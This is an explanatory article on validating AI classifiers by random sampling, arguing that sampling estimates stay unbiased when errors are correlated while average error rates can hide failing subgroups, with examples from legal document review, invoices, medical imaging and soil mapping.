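# Validating AI classifiers by sampling when errors are correlated

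## Classifier errors, error rates and random samples

A classifier assigns each item in a collection to a class. In a lawsuit, for example, an AI classifier may sort a company's email and files into "relevant" and "not relevant", so that lawyers need to read only the relevant ones before they hand documents to the other side. People usually check such a system by drawing a random sample of its decisions, having a person judge the same documents afresh, and generalizing the result to the decisions they did not check. Pollsters and auditors relied on the same statistics long before AI. People disagree about whether the method still works when a classifier's errors have common causes.

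Suppose a classifier has sorted 200,000 documents, too many to reread, and someone must judge how well it did. The impressions of the people who ran the search are a poor guide. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026), a law-journal article three of whose five authors work at the software company Relativity, cites a keyword-search experiment that David Blair and M. E. Maron published in 1985. Experienced lawyers who knew the documents well believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant ones, but they were finding about 20%.

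### Four outcomes and five rates

Each document is either relevant or not, and the classifier either marks it as relevant or discards it, so there are four possible outcomes. The figures below are invented and serve as the running example.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Marked not relevant (the discard set) | 4,000 | 176,000 | 180,000 |
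| Total | 20,000 | 180,000 | 200,000 |

The classifier makes 8,000 errors. Half are false alarms, irrelevant documents that it marked, and half are misses, relevant documents that it discarded. The two numbers are equal only because the classifier happens to mark exactly as many documents as there are relevant ones. The table assumes we know the true class of every document. In practice we have to use a reference label instead, usually a human expert's judgement, which can be wrong.

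Five rates follow from the four cells.

| Rate | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all documents | 192,000 ÷ 200,000 = 96% |
| Precision | relevant documents marked ÷ all documents marked | 16,000 ÷ 20,000 = 80% |
| Recall | relevant documents marked ÷ all relevant documents | 16,000 ÷ 20,000 = 80% |
| Elusion | relevant documents discarded ÷ all documents discarded | 4,000 ÷ 180,000 = 2.2% |
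| Prevalence | relevant documents ÷ all documents | 20,000 ÷ 200,000 = 10% |

Prevalence is a property of the documents and doesn't depend on the classifier. Lawyers call it richness, and they often say "responsive" where this table has "relevant". Grossman and Cormack (2013) wrote the definitions in *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review* because they saw that lawyers widely misunderstood the statistical terms.

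One common mistake is to read elusion as the reverse of recall, so that 2.2% elusion would mean 97.8% recall. The two rates have different denominators. Elusion divides the misses by the discard set, which is usually huge, while recall depends on the misses as a share of the relevant documents, which may be few. The exact relation is

recall = 1 − elusion × (size of discard set ÷ number of relevant documents).

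In the running example the ratio in brackets is 180,000 ÷ 20,000 = 9, so each percentage point of elusion lowers recall by nine points. Ahmadia and colleagues give a case with the same ratio and a worse outcome. Of a million documents, 100,000 are relevant. The classifier marks 100,000 as relevant, and 55% of those actually are. The discard set holds the other 45,000 relevant documents, so recall is only 55% even though elusion is only 5%.

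Accuracy is also a poor guide when most documents are irrelevant. A classifier that discarded all 200,000 documents in the running example would be 90% accurate but have zero recall. If only 2,000 documents were relevant instead of 20,000, and the classifier marked 500 documents, all correctly, its accuracy would be 99.25% and its elusion 0.75%, even though it missed three quarters of the relevant documents.

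The same problem occurs outside document review. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of a manual on scientific evidence for American judges, discuss a home pregnancy test that its maker advertised as 99.5% accurate, based on one error in 200 results. But 198 of the 200 women were pregnant, so the maker had almost no data on how often the test gives a positive result for a woman who is not pregnant. A single accuracy figure combines false positives and false negatives, so people can fail to notice that there is little data on one of them.

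### What a random sample gives

Nobody has the four-cell table for a real collection, because filling it in would require people to read every item, which is the work the classifier was meant to save. People instead estimate the error rates from a sample.

The basic design is the simple random sample. The population is the listed set of items about which someone wants to make a claim. A sample of fixed size n is simple random if every set of n items on the list has the same chance of being drawn. Many descriptions require only that each item have an equal chance, which is a weaker condition. Suppose the 200,000 documents sit in 400 boxes of 500, and someone picks one box at random and reads all of it. Each document had a 1 in 400 chance of selection, but two documents from different boxes could never have been drawn together. The formulas below do not hold for this kind of sample.

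To estimate precision, a reviewer draws a random sample of 400 of the 20,000 marked documents and finds that 320 of them, or 80%, are relevant. The rule "use the share in the sample" is an estimator, and the 80% is an estimate. Another sample of 400 might have given 78% or 81.5%. Bias and variance describe how an estimator behaves over all the samples that could have been drawn. Bias is the gap between the average of all those estimates and the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to random sampling.

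For a simple random sample the share in the sample has no bias, and since the chance comes from the lottery and not from the documents, this holds whether or not the errors share a cause. Its variance is

p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1),

where p is the true share, n the sample size and N the population size. With p = 0.8 and n = 400 the first factor is 0.0004, whose square root is 0.02, a standard error of two percentage points. The true p is unknown, so in practice the reviewer puts the sample's own share in its place.

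A 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above it, here from 76% to 84%. If many reviewers each drew their own sample of 400 and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true precision. The 95% is not the probability that the true precision lies between 76% and 84%, because in this theory the true value is fixed and only the sample is random. It is also not the share of repeated estimates that would fall inside this particular interval. Kaye and Stern cite simulations in which that share was about 83% on average.

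The population size appears only in the second factor of the formula, (N − n)/(N − 1). For a sample of 400 documents out of 20,000, this factor is 0.98, which lowers the standard error from 2.00 percentage points to 1.98. For 400 out of two million, it is practically 1, so making the pile a hundred times as large raises the standard error by only 0.02 percentage points. Each random draw is equally informative about the share of relevant documents, however large the pile, and population size matters only when the sample is a large part of the population. The manual illustrates this with the valuation of Richard Nixon's presidential papers, where appraisers sampled 500 of 20,000 boxes. In a simplified version of the case, the average box was worth $2,000, with a standard error of about $100, and Kaye and Stern leave out the correction for population size because it makes so little difference.

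The sample size, by contrast, matters a great deal, but halving the standard error takes four times as many documents. A reviewer who wants precision to within two points instead of four must read about 1,600 documents. Lawyers cite a sample size of 385, which gives a margin of five points either way when the true share is near 50%. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that estimating recall to that margin takes 385 relevant documents. If 10% of the collection is relevant, a random sample of the whole collection would need about 3,850 documents to include that many.

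Population size does matter when converting a percentage to a count. If an estimate of precision is off by two percentage points, the estimated number of correctly marked documents is off by 400 when 20,000 are marked, and by 40,000 when two million are marked.

The estimate equals the true value plus bias plus sampling error, and the standard error measures only the sampling error. The standard example of such bias is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, which Kaye and Stern retell. The magazine had replies from 2.4 million people and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 57% to 43%. Roosevelt won with 62%. The magazine had taken its names from sources such as telephone books and club lists, which over-represented affluent people, and only 24% of the people it wrote to had answered. The sampling error of 2.4 million random replies would have been negligible. A reviewer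 who checks the 400 documents that are easiest to open has the same problem on a smaller scale, and reading 4,000 such documents would not remove the bias.

### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose a reviewer draws 300 documents from a discard set of 180,000 and finds none relevant. The estimate of elusion is zero, and so is its estimated standard error, because p(1 − p) is zero when p is zero. The usual confidence interval therefore has zero width. This is too narrow, because a discard set with a few relevant documents will often yield a sample with none.

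A better approach is to ask how high elusion could be before a clean sample became a real surprise. Call the true elusion p. One random draw turns up an irrelevant document with probability 1 − p, and n draws all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves p ≈ 3/n. If elusion were any higher than 3/n, a clean sample would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. This is the rule of three: after n checks without an error, the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n. (The bound is one-sided. An interval that reserves 2.5% for each tail would give about 3.7/n.)

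Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, credit the rule to medical statistics papers from 1981 and 1983 and call it very accurate for large n. The upper limit it gives is slightly too high, which makes it cautious. In one study that Kaye and Stern describe, firearms examiners compared 45 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns and never declared a false match. The manual gives an upper limit of 6.5% for their error rate, and the rule gives 3/45, or 6.7%. With only ten checks, the rule gives 30%, compared with 26% from the exact calculation.

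For the reviewer with 300 clean documents, the upper bound on elusion is 1%, or 1,800 relevant documents in the discard set. In the running example, where elusion is really 2.2%, the chance of drawing a clean sample of 300 is only about 1 in 850. Whether 1,800 is a small number depends on how many relevant documents the classifier found. If it found 16,000, missing 1,800 would mean a recall of about 90%, but if it found only 1,800, the same clean sample would be compatible with a recall of 50%.

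The derivation multiplies the probabilities of n separate checks, which requires justification. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. A surgeon who applies it has to assume that the operations are independent and carry the same risk. A reviewer who draws documents at random from a fixed list needs no such assumption about the documents, because the random draw supplies the probabilities. If the reviewer draws without replacement, each irrelevant document removed leaves a slightly higher proportion of relevant ones, so the probability of finding none is somewhat lower than (1 − p)ⁿ and the bound still holds.

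### Two versions of the example

The four cells show how many errors the classifier made but not which documents it got wrong, so very different situations can produce the same counts. In the scattered version of the example, the 4,000 misses are spread over all document types, with a few contracts, a few spreadsheets and many emails, and have nothing in common. In the concentrated version, the misses are the 4,000 scanned forms in the discard set. All of these forms are relevant, and the classifier missed them for the same reason, perhaps because the software could not extract text from the scans. Both versions have 96% accuracy, 80% precision, 80% recall and 2.2% elusion.

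In the concentrated version, the errors are correlated because they share a cause, so where one occurs, others tend to occur too. Does a random sample measure the error rate as well here as in the scattered version? If so, what can't we learn from the error rate alone?

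## Why a random sample measures the error rate even when errors are correlated

A simple random sample measures the error rate equally well whether the errors in the example are scattered or concentrated. Many people expect otherwise, reasoning that sampling formulas assume independent observations and that errors with a common cause aren't independent. Prove AI, a company that builds tools for auditing AI systems, makes this argument in a blog post about spot checks on automated invoice processing.

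### The independence objection

A reviewer who spot-checks invoices counts the errors in a sample and projects the result onto the rest. According to the post, this is sound only when each item's chance of being wrong is roughly independent of every other item's. Human typing errors roughly meet this condition, because a tired clerk mixes up digits at random over the day. AI errors are often correlated. Software that misreads the tax field on one vendor's layout will probably misread it on every invoice from that vendor, and if it mishandles one multi-page invoice, it probably mishandles all of them. A model update may also introduce a new kind of error from that date on. The post concludes that because such errors come in groups, a small sample with no errors is weaker evidence than it may seem.

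In the post's example, a company receives 40,000 invoices in a quarter. A reviewer samples 200 and finds three bad ones, an error rate of 1.5%. If all three came from one vendor's layout, the error rate might be close to 100% for that layout and close to zero for most other invoices.

Prove AI is right about how AI systems fail. Its claim about clerks is shakier, since a clerk who has misunderstood a tax rule will misapply it every time. But its main mistake is the claim about sampling, because projecting an error rate from a simple random sample doesn't require the errors to be independent. It only requires the draw to be random, and whoever draws the sample controls that.

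### The proof

Suppose a classifier sorts five documents, A to E, and gets two of them wrong. A reviewer draws two of the five at random, so there are ten possible samples. If the errors are A and B, which came off the same faulty scanner, three of the samples contain no error, six contain one, and one contains both. If the errors are A and D, which have nothing in common, the counts are the same. In both cases the average error rate over the ten samples is 40%, which is the true rate.

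The general proof treats the errors as fixed, because the classifier has made every decision before anyone draws a sample. For items numbered 1 to N, let eᵢ be 1 if the decision on item i is wrong and 0 if it is right. If M decisions are wrong, the error rate is M/N. Certain eᵢ may equal 1 because of a shared cause, but their values no longer depend on chance.

Chance enters with the draw. Let Iᵢ be 1 if item i enters the sample and 0 if it doesn't. In a simple random sample of n items, each item has an inclusion probability of n/N. The error rate in the sample is

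ê = (1/n) × Σ Iᵢeᵢ,

where the sum runs over all N items. Over all possible samples, the average of Iᵢ is n/N, so the average of ê is

(1/n) × Σ (n/N)eᵢ = (1/N) × Σ eᵢ = M/N.

The estimate is therefore unbiased. This step uses only each item's own probability of being included in the sample, so it holds even when errors are correlated.

If correlation did any harm, it would have to be through the variance, which depends on pairs of items:

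Var(ê) = (1/n²) × [Σ eᵢ² Var(Iᵢ) + Σ eᵢeⱼ Cov(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)].

The second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items. The product eᵢeⱼ is 1 when both decisions are wrong and 0 otherwise. If some pairs were more likely than others to enter the sample together, it would matter which pairs of decisions were both wrong. (This happens when a reviewer draws whole boxes of documents, for example.) In a simple random sample, however, every pair has the same chance of entering together, so the covariance is the same for every pair:

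Cov(Iᵢ, Iⱼ) = −(n/N)(1 − n/N)/(N − 1).

It is slightly negative because each item in the sample takes up a place that another item could have had. As a constant, it can move outside the sum, and the sum that remains simply counts the pairs of errors. M errors form M(M − 1) ordered pairs, whether they all come from one vendor or from M different vendors. With Var(Iᵢ) = (n/N)(1 − n/N), the expression simplifies to

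Var(ê) = (1 − n/N) × S²/n, where S² = M(N − M)/(N(N − 1)).

S² is the variance of the eᵢ in the population, and it depends only on M and N. The formula containing S² is equivalent to p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) from the discussion of standard errors, and no term in it depends on which items are wrong together.

The same holds for the whole distribution, and so for any confidence interval that follows from it. The probability that the sample contains exactly k errors is

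C(M, k) × C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. Apart from k, the only quantities in it are the size of the population, the number of errors and the size of the sample.

### The discard set and the invoices

Suppose a reviewer estimates elusion in the running example by drawing 1,800 documents at random from the discard set of 180,000, which contains 4,000 misses. The formulas give an average of 40 misses in the sample, with a standard deviation of 6.2, so about 95% of samples will contain between 28 and 52. Dividing by the sample size gives an average elusion estimate of 2.2%, with a standard error of 0.35 percentage points.

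These figures are correct for both versions of the example. In the concentrated version, the sample contains 1% of the discard set and so, on average, 1% of the 4,000 scanned forms. Drawing one form barely lowers the chance that the next document drawn is also a form, from 4,000 in 180,000 to 3,999 in 179,999.

One fault explains all 40 scanned forms, so they amount to a single observation about whether the software can read scans. But elusion also depends on how many scans there are, and the share of scans among the 1,800 draws is a good measure of that.

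The invoice example works the same way, but with only three errors in 200, the usual interval of two standard errors either side is a poor choice, as it would run from −0.2% to 3.2%. The reasoning behind the rule of three gives a better interval. The upper limit is the error rate at which only 2.5% of samples would contain three errors or fewer, and the lower limit is the rate at which only 2.5% would contain three or more. These limits are about 4.3% and 0.3%. The reviewer's best estimate is that 600 of the 40,000 invoices are bad, but the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to about 1,700. The range is wide because 200 is a small sample for such a low error rate, not because the errors are correlated.

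Suppose one vendor sent 600 invoices, all bad, and the other 39,400 are fine. The overall error rate is then 1.5%, as the sample suggested. Prove AI contrasts this case with a uniform error rate of 1.5%, but the average is the same in both cases, and the sample estimates the average. A reader who takes 1.5% to be each vendor's rate is misreading the average, but that doesn't make the estimate wrong.

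If 600 of the 40,000 invoices are bad, a random sample of 200 will miss all of them about 5% of the time, whether the 600 come from one vendor or from hundreds. The post's warning about clean samples is therefore also wrong when applied to the overall error rate.

The objection would be valid if the reviewer had taken the first 200 invoices of the quarter. Whether that batch contained any invoices from the faulty vendor would depend on when the vendor sends its bills, and the proof would not apply.

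### The realised error rate and the long-run rate

The proof above uses design-based inference, where the only source of chance is the draw of the sample. Independence between errors does matter in model-based inference, which people easily confuse with design-based inference because the formulas look alike. Model-based inference treats the errors themselves as outcomes of a random process. The collection at hand is then one of many that the process could have produced, and the statistician may want to know the long-run error rate, which is the average over all of them.

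Suppose that 600 of a company's 40,000 invoices each quarter come from one vendor, which chooses between two layouts at random, with equal probability, at the start of the quarter. The company's software misreads every invoice in one layout and makes no other errors. The error rate in any quarter is therefore either 1.5% or zero, and the long-run rate is 0.75%. A random sample from a bad quarter will give an estimate near 1.5%, which is right for that quarter but twice the long-run rate. Checking all 40,000 invoices would give the quarter's exact error rate but not the long-run rate, because the vendor chose a layout only once that quarter.

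Now suppose the vendor tosses a separate coin for each invoice. On average 300 of the 600 will be wrong, with a standard deviation of about 12, so about 95% of quarters will have an error rate between 0.69% and 0.81%. The quarter's rate and the long-run rate are then nearly the same, so a sample that measures one also measures the other. Ignoring the distinction does little harm when errors are independent and the collection is large, but it can lead to serious mistakes when errors have a shared cause, and the independence objection is right to that extent.

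The error rate in the collection at hand is called the realised rate. A sample's distance from the long-run rate has two parts:

estimate − long-run rate = (estimate − realised rate) + (realised rate − long-run rate).

A larger sample brings the estimate closer to the realised rate, but it doesn't reduce the gap between the realised rate and the long-run rate. That gap tends to be larger when errors share causes.

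The Dutch statistician Dick Brus, who works on soil surveys, compares the two kinds of variance in a text that also appeared as part of a 2021 journal article. As Brus, in *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, explains, if n observations have an average correlation ρ̄ with one another, the variance of their mean around the long-run mean is

(σ²/n) × {1 + (n − 1)ρ̄},

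where σ² is the variance of a single observation under the model. Without correlation, the part in braces equals 1. With correlation it is larger, and statisticians often describe the loss as a smaller effective sample size, n/{1 + (n − 1)ρ̄}. This is the number of independent observations that would say as much about the long-run mean.

Brus simulated a population of 100 points on a grid, where neighbouring points tended to have similar values, and drew ten of them at random. The average correlation within the sample was 0.135, so the ten points gave as much evidence about the long-run mean as about 4.5 independent ones. He then increased the sample until it included all 100 points. The design-based variance fell to zero because every point had been measured, but the model-based variance was still 0.051. To check this figure, he simulated 10,000 such populations, and the variance of their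 means was also 0.051. By the formula, measuring all 100 points gives only as much evidence about the long-run mean as about 20 independent observations, even though it gives the population's own mean exactly.

The correction can be drastic in large samples. With an average correlation of just 0.01, it would reduce the 1,800 documents from the discard set to an effective sample size of 95. That would be a reasonable caution when estimating the classifier's typical elusion across many collections with similar shared causes of error. But it would be a mistake to apply the correction when estimating elusion in this discard set, where the standard error is still 0.35 percentage points.

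Which rate matters depends on the decision. A lawyer who must say whether a particular set of documents is complete needs the realised rate. A firm choosing software for its next ten cases cares more about the long-run rate, and a sample from one old case is much weaker evidence for that. De Gruijter and ter Braak (1990) make a similar distinction for soil surveys in *Model-Free Estimation from Spatial Samples*. They say the mean of the actual region is more relevant to an inventory, while the parameters of a model may interest someone studying the underlying process.

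Model-based inference doesn't require a random sample, and with a good model it gets more precision from the same number of observations. But its guarantees hold only within the model. In another simulation, Brus sampled a field of values generated by a model with a mean of 10, choosing mostly places where the values were high. He then predicted the remaining values with a standard mapping method that textbooks describe as unbiased, and the predictions were too high by 0.48 on average. The method is unbiased only when averaged over all the fields the model could have generated, sampled at the same places. Its predictions for the one field that exists can still be too high or too low on average if someone chose the places badly.

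### The same dispute in soil and map science

Soil scientists had this argument decades ago. By the late 1980s, many specialists in spatial statistics took it for granted that classical sampling theory didn't apply to soil, because soil at two nearby spots is usually similar. De Gruijter and ter Braak quoted several published statements of this view and called it "both false and unfortunate". They said it confuses two branches of statistics. The methods that R. A. Fisher and others developed for classical statistical inference rely on an assumption of independence, but the sampling theory that Jerzy Neyman and others developed does not. If a surveyor picks two locations at random and independently of each other, the two measurements are independent however the soil varies, because their independence comes from how the surveyor picked the locations.

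Whether two measurements are correlated depends on the random process that generates them. Brus teaches this by asking his students whether measurements of soil carbon at two points 20 centimetres apart are correlated. Most say yes, but he answers that nobody can tell, because correlation requires two series of numbers and here there are only two numbers. He simulated two random processes that could generate such series. When he drew two random points from one map 1,000 times, the first values showed no correlation with the second, although the map had obvious spatial patterns. When he kept two points fixed 10 metres apart and generated 1,000 different maps, the values at the two points were correlated.

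The confusion has affected both sample size calculations and variance formulas. R. J. Barnes published a method for calculating how many samples a geological site needs, on the premise that geological data are not independent. According to Brus, De Gruijter and ter Braak's reply, *Design-based versus model-based sampling strategies* (1992), showed that simple random sampling would need fewer points than Barnes's design. Brus also found published corrections to the classical variance formula that contradict each other. Some authors claimed that the formula underestimates the variance when data are spatially correlated. Others subtracted the average covariance from it, which would mean that it overestimates the variance. In his analysis, the first group had confused the population mean with the model mean, and the second had confused the population variance with the model variance.

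*Statistical Analysis in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation*, written in response to such criticism, defends effective sample size as a valid concept for both kinds of inference. It argues that each sampled point contains information about its neighbours, which design-based inference ignores. A simple random sample does ignore this information, but that only loses some precision. It doesn't bias the estimate or make its standard error wrong. A surveyor who wants the extra precision can spread the points evenly over the area, and in Brus's simulations the averages of evenly spaced samples varied considerably less than those of simple random ones. The article also defines effective sample size in a way that causes difficulty for its argument, as the number of draws from a randomly arranged population that would give the same sampling error. If "randomly arranged" means the same values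 shuffled over the map, the proof above shows that shuffling makes no difference to a simple random sample, so the effective sample size is just the actual sample size.

The argument resumed over maps made with machine learning, which are a closer parallel to AI classifiers. A model learns from field measurements at some locations and predicts the values everywhere else. Researchers commonly check the map's accuracy by cross-validation, in which they withhold some of the measurements, train the model on the rest, and compare its predictions with the withheld values. The withheld locations are often close to the training locations, which can make the test too easy. The best-known criticism is *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020), which is about a map of forest biomass in central Africa. The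 model appeared to explain between 14% and 53% of the variation in biomass, depending on the method of evaluation. The critics proposed spatial cross-validation, which tests the model only at locations far from the training data.

Wadoux, Heuvelink, Brus and a colleague (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that spatial correlation does not invalidate an accuracy estimate from a probability sample (a random sample with known inclusion probabilities). They tested the claim on a 928 by 1,642 kilometre part of the Amazon basin that already had a biomass map. They treated that map as the truth, so they could compute a model's real error over the whole area and compare it with any estimate. They trained a model on 500 grid cells, estimated its error in several ways, and repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the training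 cells.

| Method of estimating the error | Training cells spread out | Training cells in clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random sample of 500 cells | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Ordinary cross-validation | Nearly unbiased | Too optimistic |
| Spatial cross-validation | Too pessimistic | Too pessimistic |

The estimates from the separate random sample were correct on average in every case and varied little. Wadoux and colleagues made no adjustment for spatial correlation, and some of the randomly chosen test cells could lie right beside training cells. This didn't bias the estimates, because the sample contained these easy-to-predict cells in about the same proportion as the map did.

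The critics were still right about ordinary cross-validation with clustered field data. It was also too optimistic in this experiment, because the withheld points weren't a random sample of the map. Every withheld point had training points nearby, while most of the map did not. Testing a document classifier on withheld training documents carries the same risk if those documents don't resemble the rest of the collection.

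*Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) describes a consensus between the two camps that an independent probability sample of the mapped area is the ideal way to estimate accuracy. They still disagree about what to do without such a sample, a common situation in ecology because the data often come from large databases that nobody designed as samples. Linnenbrink and colleagues reran the Amazon experiment with additional scenarios and recommend cross-validation in which the withheld points are about as far from the training points as the places where the model will have to predict. A company that holds all its documents on a server can avoid this problem by drawing a random sample whenever it likes.

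The consensus took a long time to form. Thirty-one years after de Gruijter and ter Braak published their article, ISRIC, a soil research institute, reported on a lecture by Gerard Heuvelink, who co-wrote the Amazon study. He said that many researchers still believed design-based inference was invalid for spatial data.

### Design-based inference for machine learning

The principle goes back to Neyman (1934). In *Design-based individual prediction*, Zhang and Lee (2023) quote his description of inference that is valid "irrespectively of the unknown properties of the target population studied". They apply this kind of inference to machine-learning models' prediction errors, which statisticians usually treat as independent draws from a single distribution.

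Their opening example helps to explain why the confusion has lasted so long. Someone observes n units out of N and uses their average to predict each of the others. How large will the total squared error be? If the values are independent draws from a distribution with variance σ², the expected answer is

(N − n)(1 + 1/n) × σ².

If the values are fixed and the sample is a simple random one, the expected answer is

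(N − n)(1 + 1/n) × S²,

where S² is the variance in the actual population. Both σ² and S² are unknown, and the statistician estimates both with the same number, the variance in the sample. The two calculations therefore give identical results, and a user may never notice that they rest on different assumptions. The difference appears when the assumption of independence is false, or when the observed units aren't typical of the others. The model-based answer may then be wrong. The design-based answer remains valid, because Zhang and Lee derive it from the known probabilities of the draw.

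If the same sample both trains and tests a model, the measured error rate will usually be too low, because a model usually does better on items it has already seen. Sanguiao Sande and Zhang (2020), in *Design-unbiased statistical learning in survey sampling*, avoid this by repeatedly splitting the sample at random, training on one part and measuring errors only on the other. They weight those errors according to the known inclusion probabilities, which makes their estimates of population totals exactly unbiased even if the model describes the data poorly.

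Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, extend the approach to the accuracy of classifiers. They took 10,000 satellite images, some of coffee fields, as their population and repeatedly drew random samples of 200. From each sample they trained a simple classifier that labels an image according to the five most similar images in its training data, and they used the same 200 images to estimate its accuracy on the other 9,800. They did this with three sets of image features. Over 100 samples, the estimated accuracy averaged 94.5%, 96.3% and 98.9%, while the true figures were 94.4%, 96.2% and 98.9%. An individual estimate was typically off by 1.2 points for the least accurate classifier and by 0.4 points for the most accurate. The proof that the estimates are unbiased covers classifiers that assign each label at random according to the predicted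 probability, but not those that apply a fixed cut-off.

A reviewer can get an unbiased estimate of the error rate by testing a finished classifier on a fresh random sample. The proof for simple random samples treats every eᵢ as fixed before the draw, which holds as long as the sample doesn't influence the classifier's decisions. If the developers use the sampled errors to correct the classifier, the old sample no longer gives an unbiased estimate for the new version, and the reviewer has to draw another one.

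## What an average error rate does not show

A classifier with 80% recall can miss every relevant document of one kind, though a lawyer who hears the figure may assume it applies to all kinds. In the scattered version of the running example, the classifier found roughly four in five relevant documents of every kind. In the concentrated version, it found every relevant email, contract and spreadsheet but none of the 4,000 scanned forms. If the forms are signed delivery receipts and the dispute is about whether the goods arrived, the search has failed, even though the 80% is correct. This is the real problem behind the worry about correlated errors, and measuring the average more accurately does not solve it.

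*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.87 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a chest drain, which is the usual treatment and easy to see on an X-ray. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for untreated cases, in which the patient's life may depend on the diagnosis.

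An average error rate can also mislead people who use a classifier's output to compare groups. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, had GPT-3.5 label interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. Its labels matched those of trained sociologists 90.9% of the time. Secular aspirations came up about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' labels, but about three times as often in the model's. The model's labels also suggested that parents had lower educational ambitions when their eldest child was a boy, but the sociologists' labels gave no evidence of this. GPT-3.5 is old now, but a newer model with a lower average error rate could have the same fault, because the average doesn't depend on whose interviews contain the errors.

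### The chance of missing a failing group

Suppose a classifier gets every document wrong in a group that makes up a share p of the population. A random sample of n documents will contain none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the group is 0.1% of the population and the sample is 1,500 documents, that probability is 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 22%.

| Failing group, as a share of 200,000 documents | Chance that 300 draws miss it | Chance that 1,500 draws miss it | Chance that 6,000 draws miss it |
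|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (2,000 documents) | 5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.1% (200 documents) | 74% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% (20 documents) | 97% | 86% | 55% |

Even when the sample includes a document from the group, the reviewer may not notice the group. The classifier in the running example makes 8,000 errors, so a random sample of 1,500 contains about 60 of them. If 200 of the 8,000 come from one small failing group, that group contributes one or two of the 60, and the reviewer has little reason to connect those errors.

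A larger random sample helps, but it is an inefficient way to study a small group. If the group makes up 0.1% of the collection, the reviewer needs to sample about 3,000 documents for a 95% chance of drawing at least one from it. A 95% chance of drawing at least three, which might be enough to suggest a pattern, requires about 6,300 documents, of which only about six on average would come from the group. If the reviewer could list the group's members, 30 documents drawn at random from that list would be enough. If the classifier got all 30 wrong, the reviewer could conclude with 95% confidence that the group's error rate is above 90%.

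### Ways to find a failing group

The most orderly approach is to divide the population into groups in advance, perhaps by file type, language or sender, and draw a random sample from each. Every group then has its own error rate and standard error. To get an overall rate, the reviewer must weight each group's rate by the group's size. Statisticians also divide populations this way to reduce variance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did something similar with a model that found 98.1% of hip fractures overall. A radiologist labelled the fractures by type, and the model had found only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 fractures.

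The amount of reading rises with the number of groups. Sampling 100 documents from each of 40 groups means reading 4,000 documents, and by the rule of three, finding no errors in a group's 100 documents only shows that its error rate is below about 3%. A worse problem is that someone has to think of the right groups. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes an experiment with two artificial flaws in a set of images, only one of which the analysts treated as known. Dividing the images by the known flaw revealed a gap in performance but missed a much larger gap caused by the other flaw. An automatic search that used no labels for either flaw found groups that reflected the larger gap.

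In error analysis, the reviewer instead reads the errors in the sample and looks for what they have in common. In the concentrated version of the running example, the 40 or so misses in a sample of 1,800 from the discard set are all scanned forms. Anyone who looks at them will see the pattern, and finding it requires no further sampling. A radiologist discovered the problem with chest drains the same way, by looking through the model's errors and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. The method depends on the reviewer recognizing the shared feature, and it helps little with groups so small that the sample contains only one or two of their errors.

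In a targeted search, a reviewer or program looks where errors seem likely. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm to group the X-rays by the model's internal representation of them, then compared groups with high and low error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% of the low-error group. On a second dataset, of bone and joint X-rays, the same method barely separated the types of case they knew to be harder from the others. In some newer methods, a person helps during the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of errors in detecting toxic comments, using a program to choose which errors an annotator should check for a shared pattern. For several groups, this needed only 2–10% of the available group-membership labels.

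A targeted search can find a failing group with far fewer checks than a random sample, but its error rate is not an estimate of the population's, because reviewers choose documents that look likely to be wrong. A sensible reviewer would draw a random sample to estimate the overall rate, read the errors in it, and then sample further from any group that looks suspicious.

### The cost of testing many groups

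Testing more groups makes it more likely that at least one will look bad by chance. If 40 groups are all fine and the tests are independent, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the allowed 5% chance of a false conclusion by the number of tests, so showing that every group is good takes many more checks. To bound one group's error rate at 1% with 95% confidence, the reviewer needs about 300 clean checks. To bound all 40 groups at 1% with 95% confidence overall, the factor of 3 in the rule of three becomes −ln(0.05/40), or about 6.7, so the reviewer needs about 670 clean checks per group, or nearly 27,000 documents in total.

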